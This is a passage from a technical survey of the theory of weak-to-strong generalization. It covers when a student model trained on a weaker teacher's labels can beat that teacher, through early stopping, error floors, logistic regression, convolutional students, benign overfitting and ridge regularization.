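For linear networks with k = 1 and about m^1.5 inputs, the curve fitted to the student's error was 1.12 × L^2.03 for teachers of 128 to 4,096 units. At the best stopping time, the ratio of the student's error to L² approached 1 as the teacher widened. Runs with k = 10 and k = 100 supported the same conclusion.

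Overtraining reduced the gain in both kinds of network. In the ReLU runs, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's started above 1, fell well below it and then climbed back toward 1.

### A floor under the student's error

Since a student can reach roughly the square of its teacher's error, a better choice of features might be expected to reach the cube. Medvedev and colleagues proved that it can't. If the truth has mean square 1 and the teacher's error is L, then

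student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L².

This holds at every stopping time, including convergence, where the student described so far has error L and is well above the floor. It requires only that the teacher and the student are each shrinking-optimal, the property introduced earlier in connection with learning speeds. In symbols, a predictor f is shrinking-optimal for a training target h if

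E[(f − h)²] ≤ E[(af − h)²] for every a between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is a quadratic in a. For it to be lowest at a = 1, its slope there can't be positive, so ⟨f, h⟩ ≥ ‖f‖², where ⟨f, h⟩ is the average of the product of f and h over inputs and ‖f‖² is the mean square of f. Geometrically, f lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to h.

An early-stopped student meets this condition. Its coefficient in direction k is (1 − rₖ)bₖ, where bₖ is the teacher's coefficient, so ⟨f, h⟩ − ‖f‖² is the sum of (1 − rₖ)rₖbₖ² over k, and no term is negative.

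The floor then follows from geometry. Let g be the teacher and q its mean square. The student lies in the ball with center g/2 and radius √q/2, so its distance from the truth is at least the truth's distance from the center minus the radius. Expanding the squares gives

distance ≥ √((1 + L)/2 − q/4) − √q/2.

The right-hand side falls as q rises, so the student can do best when the teacher's predictions are large. But the teacher is shrinking-optimal for the truth, which forces q ≤ 1 − L. Substituting q = 1 − L into the right-hand side gives (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))/2, and squaring this gives the floor.

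For L = 0.10, the square roots are 1.1402 and 0.9487. Their difference is 0.1915, and a quarter of its square gives the floor, 0.0092. The simpler bound ¾L² gives 0.0075. In the running example, the student's lowest error is 0.0106, about 15% above the floor. The predictor whose error equals the floor has coefficients of about (0.908, 0.025). This student can't reach those coefficients because its fast coefficient never exceeds the teacher's 0.9, though a student with different features might.

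| Teacher's error | Floor on the student's error | Largest share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.0092 | 91% |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% |

For an accurate teacher, the floor is close to L². The factor of three quarters is exact only at L = 2/3. The last rows of the table matter more in practice because they show that a very weak teacher can't produce a good student. Medvedev and colleagues compare this with boosting, in which a learner builds an accurate predictor by combining predictors that are only slightly better than chance. A shrinking-optimal student can't do that with a single teacher's labels.

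The floor doesn't depend on the kernel, the student's width or where the target lies. It applies even if the student's features are pretrained or chosen to suit the target, provided that the output weights start at zero. A student that starts from pretrained output weights is therefore exempt. The floor also applies if the student trains to convergence with a ridge penalty or any other convex penalty that is smallest at zero, so early stopping isn't what limits the gain to a square.

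### Chains of students

A student could also teach another student, and so on down a chain. The floor for a single student doesn't carry over automatically, because each student is shrinking-optimal only for the labels it trained on. For example, suppose the teacher is (1, 0), the first student is (0.5, 0.5) and the second is (0, 0.5). Each student is shrinking-optimal for the model before it. But the second is orthogonal to the original teacher, so shrinking it to zero would bring it closer to that teacher.

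Size is easier to follow through a chain. The condition ⟨f, h⟩ ≥ ‖f‖² implies that f has a mean square no larger than h's, so predictions never grow from one student to the next. The original teacher's mean square is at most 1 − L, and the truth's is 1. Every student in the chain is therefore at a distance of at least 1 − √(1 − L) from the truth, which gives

error of any student in the chain ≥ (1 − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¼L².

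Here L is still the original teacher's error, and the floor is the same for a chain of any length. For L = 0.10 the floor is 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for a single student. The theorem does not show whether any chain gets that low.

Students that share the same kernel directions gain nothing from the weaker bound. Each student multiplies the coefficients it receives by fractions between 0 and 1, so the last student's coefficients are still fractions of the original teacher's. The last student is therefore shrinking-optimal for the original teacher, so the single-student floor applies to it. A chain could get below that floor only if its students learned along different directions.

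## The same pattern in classification: logistic regression and a small convolutional network

In the theorems so far, the student minimizes squared error on fixed features and starts from zero. None of these conditions is necessary for a gain that appears during training and then disappears. Such a gain also occurs in classification, where a model sorts inputs into two classes and its error is the share it gets wrong, but the cause there is different.

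### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives an input x the score ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is a vector of weights, and predicts class 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−⟨θ, x⟩)). Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) study this model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*. They focus on students that have some ability before they see the teacher's labels and can improve on both that ability and the teacher. According to PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory*, an automated summary of the paper, weak-to-strong generalization is nearly inevitable for certain input distributions, even if the student has no more capacity than the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi group this result with the early-stopping results because the gain depends on stopping training before it converges.

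A short calculation shows how this can happen in one simple case, whose assumptions may differ from those of Geng, Hansen and Li's theorem. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and the true class depends on which side of a plane the input falls. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers. The student starts at some nonzero θ₀ and trains on unlimited inputs, each labeled with the class the teacher assigns it.

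Gradient flow moves θ by the average of (pseudo-label − predicted probability) × x. For Gaussian inputs this average has a closed form:

dθ/dt = u/√(2π) − sθ.

Here u is the teacher's weight vector scaled to length 1, and s, which is always positive, is the average slope of the logistic function at the student's current scores. The first term moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and the second shrinks the student's current weights. The solution is therefore a(t)θ₀ + b(t)u, where a starts at 1 and shrinks, and the ratio b/a grows without limit. The student's direction turns steadily from its starting direction toward the teacher's, along the shortest arc between them, but never reaches it.

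A linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the direction of its weight vector. A classifier at an angle of 36° to the truth gets 36/180 of the inputs wrong, so it is 80% accurate, and one at 54° is 70% accurate. A classifier's error direction is the part of its weight vector perpendicular to the truth. If the student's and teacher's error directions are at right angles, a mixture of the two classifiers keeps the truth they share while their errors partly average out, much like averaging two independent measurements. The table follows two students of a 70% accurate teacher.

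| Share of the turn completed | Student starting at 80% | Student starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 25% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| 75% | 75.9% | 74.0% |
| 100% (limit) | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The second student has the same capacity and accuracy as its teacher but still gains more than 5 points, because it makes different mistakes. The first student gains less than 2 points over its starting accuracy. If it trains for too long, it loses 10 points and ends up less accurate than it was before training.

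### Why the gain is nearly inevitable

The gain depends on c, the cosine of the angle between the two error directions. If both classifiers are better than chance, the student passes through a point where it beats both its starting accuracy and the teacher's exactly when

c < the smaller of tan A / tan B and tan B / tan A,

where A is the student's starting angle to the truth and B is the teacher's. For an 80% student and a 70% teacher, the threshold is 0.53. If the two are equally accurate, the threshold is 1, so any difference between their mistakes is enough.

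In two dimensions there are only two error directions, left and right of the truth. If the student and the teacher err on opposite sides, the student passes through the truth as it turns and is briefly perfect. If they err on the same side and one is more accurate, training never makes the student better than the more accurate of the two. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions c is typically about 0.03 in size, so a random 70% teacher almost never reaches the threshold of 0.53. One precise meaning of "nearly inevitable" is therefore that, with the accuracies fixed and the teacher's mistakes drawn at random, the probability of a gain tends to 1 as the dimension grows.

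The number of dimensions needed depends on how far apart the two models are. With the same teacher, a student that starts at 99% has a threshold of only 0.023, and roughly a quarter of random teachers in 1,000 dimensions would exceed it. Real models that share training data may also make similar mistakes, and then c isn't small however many dimensions there are.

If the student starts at zero, θ is always a multiple of u, so the student makes the same decisions as the teacher from the first step onward and never gains. This matches the earlier result that a student with no prior knowledge needs unequal learning speeds to gain. Stopping early here preserves part of what the student knew beforehand, whereas in the random-feature theorems it keeps out teacher mistakes that the student learns slowly.

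### What happens in the limit

A linear classifier can reproduce the teacher's labels perfectly, so the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite θ. The student's weights grow without bound, and only their direction converges. As they grow, the slope s falls and the weight vector turns more slowly. The angle between student and teacher shrinks roughly like exp(−0.5 t^(2/3)), compared with exp(−λt) under squared loss. If the teacher supplies probabilities instead of classes, the weight vector turns in the same way, but the student ends at the teacher's exact weights. In both cases the student's accuracy tends to the teacher's, so the copying argument doesn't depend on squared error.

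An earlier paper with two of the same authors has a theorem in which training length appears explicitly. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use two teachers, one better than the other, and train a student to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse one's. With their loss, each example changes the weights by an amount that doesn't depend on the student's current weights. The average path is therefore a straight line,

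θ₀ + λ(θ_c − θ_r),

where θ_c and θ_r are the better and worse teachers' weight vectors, scaled to length 1, and λ is proportional to training time. The difference between the teachers points partly toward the truth even if both are poor, and its remaining part is error.

Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the student's, the better teacher's and the worse teacher's angles to the truth. The student improves at first if

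κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap

is positive, where the overlap measures how far the teachers' difference reinforces the student's existing mistakes. Geng and colleagues prove that, in high enough dimension, training for a number of steps proportional to κ then raises the student's cosine by at least a constant times κ². The proof expands the cosine around the starting point. The first-order term is the improvement, the second-order term is the damage from the teachers' errors, and the number of steps is small enough that the improvement dominates. With an 80% student and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

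The theorem guarantees an improvement at that training length but doesn't cover what happens afterward, which can be worked out from the straight line. If all the error directions are perpendicular and θ₀ has length 1, the 80% student peaks at 80.2% when λ is about 0.08, is back at 80% by 0.16, and keeps falling. Its direction approaches that of θ_c − θ_r, which is only 57% accurate, so a student that trains for long enough ends up worse than either teacher. The loss has no minimum here because it falls without limit as the student disagrees more with the worse teacher. This is why the outcome differs from the single-teacher case, where the student ends up level with its teacher.

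### A convolutional student that learns its features

Logistic regression still uses fixed features, but Oh and colleagues let the student train its first layer, so the features change. Each input consists of three patches in random order. Two carry signals that depend on the class, and the third is Gaussian noise. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be an easy signal, the tail might be a hard one, and the grass behind the dog might be noise.

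A fraction p_e of inputs contains only easy signals, a fraction p_h only hard ones, and a fraction p_b contains one of each. An easy signal always looks the same for a given class. A hard signal appears as either ν or −ν, where ν is a vector that belongs to the class.

The teacher is linear and adds up its scores for the three patches. It always gives ν and −ν opposite scores, so the hard signal is useless to it. It therefore gets exactly half of the hard-only inputs wrong, and its total error is at least p_h/2. Oh and colleagues prove that a teacher trained by gradient descent comes close to this minimum.

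The student's first layer has m ReLU filters for each class. Its second layer is fixed and computes the difference between the two classes' average filter outputs. One filter can respond to ν and ignore −ν while another does the reverse, so two filters per class are enough for zero error. We still need to explain how the student learns these filters from a teacher that can't use the hard signal.

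The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both signals. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the student sees their hard signals paired with the right labels. Hard-only inputs contribute almost nothing at first, because half of their labels are wrong and the resulting updates cancel. The net update toward the hard signal is therefore proportional to p_b, and the theorems require p_b to be much larger than p_h.

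### Plentiful data: a gain at an early stopping time

The student can lower its training loss by learning signals or by memorizing the noise patch of each example. Signals recur across examples and each noise patch occurs only once, so with more data the signals grow faster relative to the noise. Oh and colleagues call data abundant when the number of pseudo-labeled examples, n, is at least a large constant times

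σ² d log T* / (p_b ‖ν‖²),

where σ is the noise level, d the dimension of a patch, ‖ν‖ the length of a hard signal and T* the largest number of training steps they consider.

They prove that with high probability there is then a stopping time, at most of order

m / (η (2p_e + p_b) ‖μ‖²),

at which the student predicts the true class of every training input. Here η is the step size and ‖μ‖ is the length of an easy signal. The factor 2p_e + p_b is the average number of easy patches per input, so the time is shorter when easy signals are common or strong. At this moment the student agrees with every correct pseudo-label and disagrees with every wrong one, and its training loss is still large.

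On new inputs, its error is at most

(p_e + p_b) exp(−n(2p_e + p_b)² ‖μ‖⁴ / (Cσ⁴d)) + p_h exp(−n p_b² ‖ν‖⁴ / (Cσ⁴d)),

where C is a constant. The first term covers inputs with an easy signal and the second covers hard-only inputs. Both shrink exponentially as n grows, while the teacher's error stays at p_h/2 or above.

In Oh and colleagues' synthetic experiment, p_e was 0.4 and the other two fractions were each 0.3, so the best possible linear teacher is 85% accurate. Their teacher, trained on 5,000 true labels, reached 85.1%. With 20,000 pseudo-labels, the student's test accuracy rose faster than its training accuracy and became nearly perfect while its training accuracy was still about the same as the teacher's test accuracy. The theorem predicts this, because a student that always gives the true label agrees with about 85% of the teacher's labels. Without its unknown constant, the formula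 for the stopping time gives about 2,800 steps for these settings, or 36 passes through the data, whereas Oh and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes.

### The decline that remains unproved

Oh and colleagues do not prove the later decline in test accuracy described in the background, but they offer an explanation based on the logistic loss. The loss gives each example a weight of 1/(1 + exp(margin)), where the margin is the student's score in favor of the label it was given. Once the student has learned the signals, correctly labeled examples have large positive margins and hardly affect it any more. Wrongly labeled examples have negative margins, so they still affect the student strongly.

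In their experiment, correctly labeled hard patches outnumber wrongly labeled ones by two to one. At the start, all examples have a weight of about a half, so the correct labels have more total weight. If the margins reach 1 on the correct side and −1 on the wrong side, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The wrong labels then have more total weight despite being fewer, and the student begins to unlearn the hard signals.

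This outcome doesn't necessarily follow from the copying argument. Because the student has finitely many examples, it could in principle fit every pseudo-label by keeping the signals and memorizing the noise patches of the wrongly labeled examples, and still classify new inputs correctly. Oh and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that gradient descent reaches a poor solution when good ones exist. Their explanation is plausible, but it describes the direction in which the student moves at one stage and doesn't establish where it ends up.

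### Scarce data: training to a fit can succeed or fail

When data are scarce, the student fits its labels mostly by memorizing noise. Each example has its own noise patch, so the student fits correct and wrong labels at similar rates. Their weights stay balanced, so the wrong labels never outweigh the correct majority, and the student keeps learning the hard signals from that majority.

Oh and colleagues prove that in this regime the training loss falls below any chosen level ε after a number of steps of order mn/(ηεdσ²). The result then depends on the ratio

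n p_b² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ d).

If this is above some constant, the student's error obeys the same kind of bound as in the abundant regime and can be far below the teacher's. This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels without harming its predictions on new inputs. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* finds a similar split between success and random guessing in a simpler model. The guarantee holds from the time of the fit up to a polynomially large T*, so overtraining here provably does no serious damage for a very long time.

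If the ratio is below another constant, the student's error is at least 0.12p_h. Oh and colleagues call this harmful overfitting, but while the bound rules out a nearly perfect student, it does not rule out one that beats its teacher. The teacher's error is at least 0.5p_h, so a student at 0.12p_h would have removed about three quarters of it.

In the synthetic experiment, the student ended close to the teacher's accuracy with 75 examples, where the ratio was about 0.5, and above it with 2,000 examples, where the ratio was 13.5. This fits a threshold between the two. But the settings are well outside the theorem's range. The theorem requires d to exceed the square of the teacher's sample size, which is 25 million here, and d was only 2,000. For these signals, it also limits the data-scarce regime to fewer than about 114 examples. The experiment suggests that the mechanisms operate under a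 wider range of conditions than the proofs cover.

Oh and colleagues also tested real images, the handwritten digits mentioned in the background. They made the digits 4 to 9 hard signals by dimming them to 2% of their brightness, replaced the border of each image with noise, and joined pairs of images whose digits were both odd or both even. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. The teacher was a small fully connected network trained on 500 examples and the student was a three-layer convolutional network. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

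| Pseudo-labeled examples | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% (0.45) | 84.62% (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% (0.13) | 88.34% (1.28) | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% (1.50) | 88.46% (2.85) | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% (0.52) | 87.44% (2.73) | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% (1.39) | 86.55% (1.22) | 0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls as the amount of training data increases. We would expect this if the larger training sets had reached the abundant regime, where long training does harm. Only the gain at 1,000 examples is clearly larger than the spread between runs. Every student trained for 300 passes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the students with 2,000 or 2,500 examples performed better earlier in training.

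## The case against: fully trained students that win because data or features are limited

When data were scarce, Oh and colleagues' convolutional student could fit every pseudo-label and still beat its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a student can do this without learning its own features, or even being a stronger model than its teacher. In their simplest case, teacher and student are the same linear model, and both are fully trained.

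### The student as a projection of its teacher

The inputs have p coordinates. The teacher fits n true labels that contain random noise, and because n is less than p, it fits the noise too. The student fits the teacher's predictions on m fresh inputs. As with Phuong and Lampert's linear classifiers, the student's final weights are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space spanned by those inputs. This space is random because the inputs are random, and it has m dimensions when m is below p.

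For example, suppose the teacher's weights are (2, 1) and the student is trained only on the input (1, 1), which the teacher labels 3. The projection is (1.5, 1.5), the smallest weight vector that fits this label. If the student is also trained on the input (1, 0), with the label 2, only (2, 1) fits both labels, so the student copies the teacher exactly. In general, p random inputs determine all p weights, so the gain is exactly zero when m is at least p.

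When m is below p, the student keeps more of the teacher's weight in directions where the inputs vary more. Let λᵢ be the input variance in direction i. In high dimensions, the student keeps on average a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) of the teacher's weight in that direction, where τ is the number that makes these fractions add up to m. Zeinalpour and Najafi set λᵢ = i^(−α), so a larger α makes the variance fall faster. With α = 1.8, p = 400 and m = 40, the student keeps about 99.7% of the teacher's weight in the first direction, 84% in the tenth, 7.5% in the hundredth and 0.7% in the last.

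A limited number of pseudo-labels therefore acts much like a limited training time. Write rᵢ = τ/(λᵢ + τ) for the fraction that the student discards, and bᵢ and cᵢ for the teacher's and the truth's coefficients, as in the early-stopping formula. Zeinalpour and Najafi's expression for the average gain becomes

gain = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ bᵢ(bᵢ − cᵢ) − (1/(1 − γ)) Σᵢ rᵢ² bᵢ²,

where γ is the sum of the squared kept fractions divided by m. Apart from the different rᵢ, the only change is the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is larger than 1. It arises because the part of the teacher that the student discards still affects the pseudo-labels. The student fits that part as if it were random noise in the labels, which adds error.

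### Why the teacher has to be noisy

If the true labels contain no noise, this student does worse than its teacher on average for every m below p. The noise-free teacher is a projection of the true weights. Zeinalpour and Najafi draw those weights at random with the same average size in every direction, so the teacher's overshoots and undershoots cancel on average within each direction. The first sum in the formula is then zero, leaving only the second.

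Label noise adds random amounts to the teacher's weights, which makes its predictions too large. The student outperforms the teacher by removing some of this excess, so the result depends on the teacher having overfitted.

Unequal variances are also necessary, just as early stopping needs unequal learning speeds. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student keeps an average fraction m/p of everything, and

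student's average error = (m/p) × teacher's error + (1 − m/p) × error of always predicting zero.

Such a student can only beat a teacher that is worse than predicting zero.

### The threshold at α = 2

Let V be the part of the teacher's error that comes from label noise. In high dimensions, nearly all of V lies in the many low-variance directions, and a student whose m is large but still a small share of p discards almost all of it. However, the student fits the discarded part as label noise, which adds (α − 1)V to its error. The student's noise error is therefore 80% of the teacher's when α = 1.8 and 120% when α = 2.2, which is why the results change at α = 2.

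Suppose m grows in proportion to p and the labels contain some noise. If α is above 1 and at most 2, the student beats the teacher at every fixed ratio m/p between 0 and 1. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, the student wins only when m/p is above a critical value. For larger α, Zeinalpour and Najafi have only partial results.

If m stays fixed while p grows, the student may also lose too much of the truth to beat the teacher. When α < 2 and the noise is low, the student does worse than the teacher at m = 1 but better once m passes a threshold. This threshold rises as the noise falls. At α = 1.8, halving a small noise variance multiplies the threshold by about 2.4. When 2 < α ≤ 2.5 and the noise is low enough, no fixed m produces a gain. These fixed-m results assume that the gain formula still holds when m is a vanishing share of p, which the underlying theorem doesn't cover.

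Zeinalpour and Najafi checked the formula by simulation, with 1,000 runs per setting, p = 400 and 200 true labels for the teacher. The table lists the values of m, up to 399, at which the student won.

| α | Noise variance | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 16 or more | 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | all | all |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 34 or more | 39 or more |
| 2.2 | 2 | up to 3, or 29 or more | up to 2, or 30 or more |

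The formula is close even for small m. In the last row, a student with one or two pseudo-labels discards nearly all of the teacher's noise. Fitting the discarded part as label noise adds less than V to the student's error, because γ is smaller when m is very small. The noise is high enough that the net reduction in error outweighs the error from losing part of the truth. With slightly more pseudo-labels, fitting the label noise adds more error, and the student does worse than the teacher until m reaches about 30.

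### When the student has more features than the teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi's other model has no label noise. It uses the linear random-feature networks for which Medvedev and colleagues proved their early-stopping results, but the student trains to convergence on a finite number of pseudo-labels. As in those results, the truth depends only on certain high-variance coordinates, called the signal coordinates, and the teacher makes errors only because it has too few units.

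Here θ is the number of signal coordinates, s the student's width and μ the number of pseudo-labels, each as a fraction of p. Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated an example with θ = 0.05, s = 0.8 and a teacher width of 0.04p. At p = 400, this means 20 signal coordinates, a student with 320 units and a teacher with 16. Their thresholds also involve a number Λ. When the teacher has fewer units than there are signal coordinates, as here, Λ is θ minus the teacher's width as a fraction of p, which gives 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01.

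If the student has fewer pseudo-labels than units, and more than θp of them, it beats the teacher when

2μ² − (s + 3θ − Λ)μ + 2θs < 0.

With these numbers, the condition is 2μ² − 0.94μ + 0.08 < 0, which holds for μ between 0.112 and 0.358. At p = 400, the student wins with about 45 to 143 pseudo-labels.

If it has more pseudo-labels than units, the condition is

μ > 2s(s − θ) / (s − θ − Λ) = 1.2/0.74 ≈ 1.62,

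so the student wins again with more than about 649.

These thresholds are exact only in the limit of large p. The errors below come from Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas for finite p, evaluated at p = 400, where the teacher's error is about 0.37.

| Pseudo-labels | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | −0.16 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| 320 | infinite | negative |
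| 500 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| unlimited | 0.35 | 0.02 |

With about 320 pseudo-labels, the student has barely enough units to fit them all, and fitting them takes enormous weights. Its expected error is infinite when the number of pseudo-labels is within one of the number of units. The gain disappears beyond 143 pseudo-labels because of this instability, not because the student has started to copy its teacher. A student with 800 units would beat its teacher with about 42 to 386 pseudo-labels and copy it exactly at 400.

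The gain beyond 649 pseudo-labels depends on the student having fewer than p = 400 units. With 320 units, it can't represent every linear function of 400 coordinates. Even with unlimited pseudo-labels, it converges to the closest approximation of the teacher that its units allow, which leaves out some of the teacher's errors. With at least 400 units and 400 pseudo-labels, the student can represent the teacher and has enough data to identify it, so it copies the teacher exactly. With unlimited pseudo-labels, a student with about 90 units would have an error of about 0.31, lower than that of the 320-unit student.

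A student can also be too narrow. It always loses if it has fewer units or fewer pseudo-labels than there are signal coordinates, because it can't recover the signal. In this example, the teacher has 16 units and the student needs more than 24 to win. The student therefore needs more units than the teacher in this model, though not in the linear model where label noise supplied the excess.

In 200 simulated runs per setting, the average gain was close to the value given by the finite-p formula except near 320 pseudo-labels. In another setting with 80 signal coordinates and 64 teacher units, the theory predicted a gain only beyond 686 pseudo-labels. The gain appeared in simulation at about 761, so the limiting threshold was about 10% too low.

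In the main example, the student removes only about 5% of the teacher's error, whereas a very wide student of the same teacher, stopped early, would reduce the error to about 0.27. If p grows with all the ratios fixed, the gain tends to zero. The teacher's error tends to 0.2, because a teacher with 16 units for every 20 signal coordinates captures only 80% of the truth, and the student has no way to learn the rest. If the teacher has more units than there are signal coordinates, however, the gain can remain a fixed share of the teacher's error as p grows.

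### Fitting wrong labels without harm

Benign overfitting is possible when a student can store the teacher's mistakes in features that hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman give a simple example. The teacher's main feature is the true label y mixed with random noise ζ:

√η y + √(1 − η) ζ,

where η is between 0 and 1. The student's main feature is y itself. Both models also have many features that contain only noise.

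The teacher's prediction is approximately ηy plus a multiple of ζ, and its error is 1 − η. The student has no access to ζ, so it learns ηy from its main feature and fits the rest of each pseudo-label with its noise features. Those features take unrelated values on new inputs, so this part of the fit has almost no effect on predictions there. The student still predicts ηy instead of y, which gives an error of (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, the teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, even though the student fits its training labels almost perfectly.

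This student gains because it can't represent its teacher's noise. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, by Wu and Sahai, rules out that explanation by giving the student every feature the teacher has. Both models predict the sign of one hidden Gaussian variable. The teacher interpolates n true labels and the student interpolates m pseudo-labels, each using the smallest weights that fit its labels. As n grows, the teacher's accuracy can fall toward 50% while the student's rises toward 100%.

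On a new input, each model's score is proportional to sx + g, where x is the hidden variable, g is independent noise of the same variance, and s measures how much signal the model has retained. Its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(s)/π,

so s = 1 gives 75% and s = 10 gives 96.8%. The teacher's s tends to zero, but its labels still agree with the truth slightly more often than chance. The student's features vary more strongly in the true direction than the teacher's do, so the smallest-weight solution picks up this faint agreement. The teacher's mistakes are spread thinly over a very large number of other directions. With enough pseudo-labels, the signal in the student's score outgrows the noise.

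In one of Wu and Sahai's settings, the teacher trains on n true labels and the student on m pseudo-labels. The student has about n² features and the teacher n^1.4. The theorem predicts that the student succeeds when m grows slightly faster than n. In simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose with m while the teacher's stayed near chance. The student's accuracy did not jump from 50% to 100%, because the theorem describes the limit of large n. In some settings the student would fail if it trained directly on the teacher's n true labels, so its success depends on having many more pseudo-labels than the teacher had true ones.

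This result is compatible with Medvedev and colleagues' proof that a very weak teacher can't produce a good student. Their limit applies to squared error, but accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, so a student whose scores are far too small can still classify every input correctly.

The student does better here because its features favor the true direction. If teacher and student have the same features, Wu and Sahai's theorem gives no gain. Wu and Sahai also expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate the teacher once pseudo-labels outnumber its features, which would happen at about 2,500 pseudo-labels in the example with n = 50.

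### Variance that the student does not inherit

In the models so far, a student with enough features eventually copies its teacher as pseudo-labels accumulate. Dong and colleagues describe a student that can keep its gain however many pseudo-labels it receives. The student and teacher each have features nearly sufficient for the task, but the features differ. For example, one might identify a car's brand from its logo and the other from the shape of its body.

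The teacher fits n noisy labels using d_w feature dimensions. The student fits N pseudo-labels using d_s dimensions, of which q overlap with the teacher's. (The overlap counts partial alignment, so q needn't be a whole number.) With Gaussian features and noise variance σ², the variances are

teacher's variance = σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1),

student's variance = σ² (q + (d_s/N)(d_w − q)) / (n − d_w − 1).

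The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the q dimensions they share, and adding pseudo-labels doesn't reduce it. In the teacher's other dimensions, the noise the teacher fitted acts like independent label noise for the student, so it averages out as the number of pseudo-labels, N, grows.

Dong and colleagues' synthetic experiments used d_w = 200 and d_s = 100. Under the formula, with an overlap q of 10 and N = 1,000 pseudo-labels, the student inherits 14.5% of the teacher's variance, and this falls toward 5% as N increases. With an overlap of 90, it inherits 50.5%, falling toward 45%. If the student's features include all of the teacher's, q equals d_w and the student inherits all of the variance.

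The reduction in variance leads to a gain only if variance makes up most of the teacher's error. The rest of the error is bias, which comes mainly from features that can't fully represent the truth, and the student can inherit it. With a noise variance of 0.01, the students in these experiments beat their teachers at both overlaps. When the noise variance was 0.0004, about the size of the error due to imperfect features, the student could fail to beat its teacher.

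Dong and colleagues also trained an image model on ages that other image models had estimated from photographs of faces. The gain was again closely related to the overlap and the number of feature dimensions. These experiments used a ridge penalty of one millionth, which is small enough to approximate training without a penalty.

### Two different end points

The argument that gains exist only before convergence applies when the student converges to the teacher's function, as in Medvedev and colleagues' theorems. The students in this section converge to different functions, so their gains at convergence don't contradict those theorems.

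| Student | What helps it beat the teacher | When it copies the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, same linear model | Fewer than p pseudo-labels, and a teacher that fitted noise | At p or more pseudo-labels |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, random features | More units than the teacher, with fewer than p units or pseudo-labels | When units and pseudo-labels both reach p |
| Wu and Sahai | Features that favor the true direction | Probably once pseudo-labels outnumber features |
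| Dong and colleagues | Features that miss part of the teacher's | When its features include all of the teacher's |

In the gain formula for early stopping, the fraction of the teacher that the student has yet to learn in each direction is exp(−λt), which goes to zero as training continues. With m pseudo-labels in p dimensions, that fraction is τ/(λ + τ), which stays above zero however long the student trains. So to predict whether a fully trained student can differ from its teacher, we need to know whether its data and features are enough to reproduce the teacher.

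A student that converges to a different solution from its teacher's doesn't necessarily outperform it, though. In the random-feature example, a student with 320 units and 500 pseudo-labels also can't copy its teacher, and it finishes training with a higher error than the teacher's.

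## Whether early stopping is special or one kind of regularization among several

A ridge penalty, like early stopping, keeps a student from copying its teacher. If the penalty works as well as early stopping, the gain doesn't depend on ending training before convergence.

With a penalty of strength r, the student minimizes half the misfit plus r/2 times the squared size of its weights. To produce a coefficient a in a direction with eigenvalue λ, it needs weights of squared size a²/λ, so slow directions cost more. If b is the teacher's coefficient, the student therefore minimizes ½(a − b)² + ra²/(2λ) in each direction, and the solution is

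a = λ/(λ + r) × b.

A student trained to convergence with penalty r learns a fraction λ/(λ + r) of the teacher, while a student trained without a penalty learns a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) by time t. Ali and colleagues compare the two by setting r = 1/t.

| λt | Learned by time t, no penalty | Kept at convergence, r = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
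| 10 | 99.995% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.0% |

Early stopping and ridge treat slow directions almost identically. In fast directions, the unlearned fraction shrinks exponentially under early stopping but only like 1/(λt) under ridge, so early stopping separates fast directions from slow ones more sharply. For example, a student that stops at t = 6.9 has learned 99.9% of a direction with eigenvalue 1 and 6.7% of a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. A ridge student needs r = 0.001 to learn 99.9% of the fast direction, and it then learns 91% of the slow one.

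### Ridge in the two-direction example

In the two-direction example, the best ridge penalty is about 0.033.

| Student | Fast direction kept | Slow direction kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence, no penalty | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |
| Trained to convergence, r = 0.033 | 96.8% | 23.3% | 0.021 |
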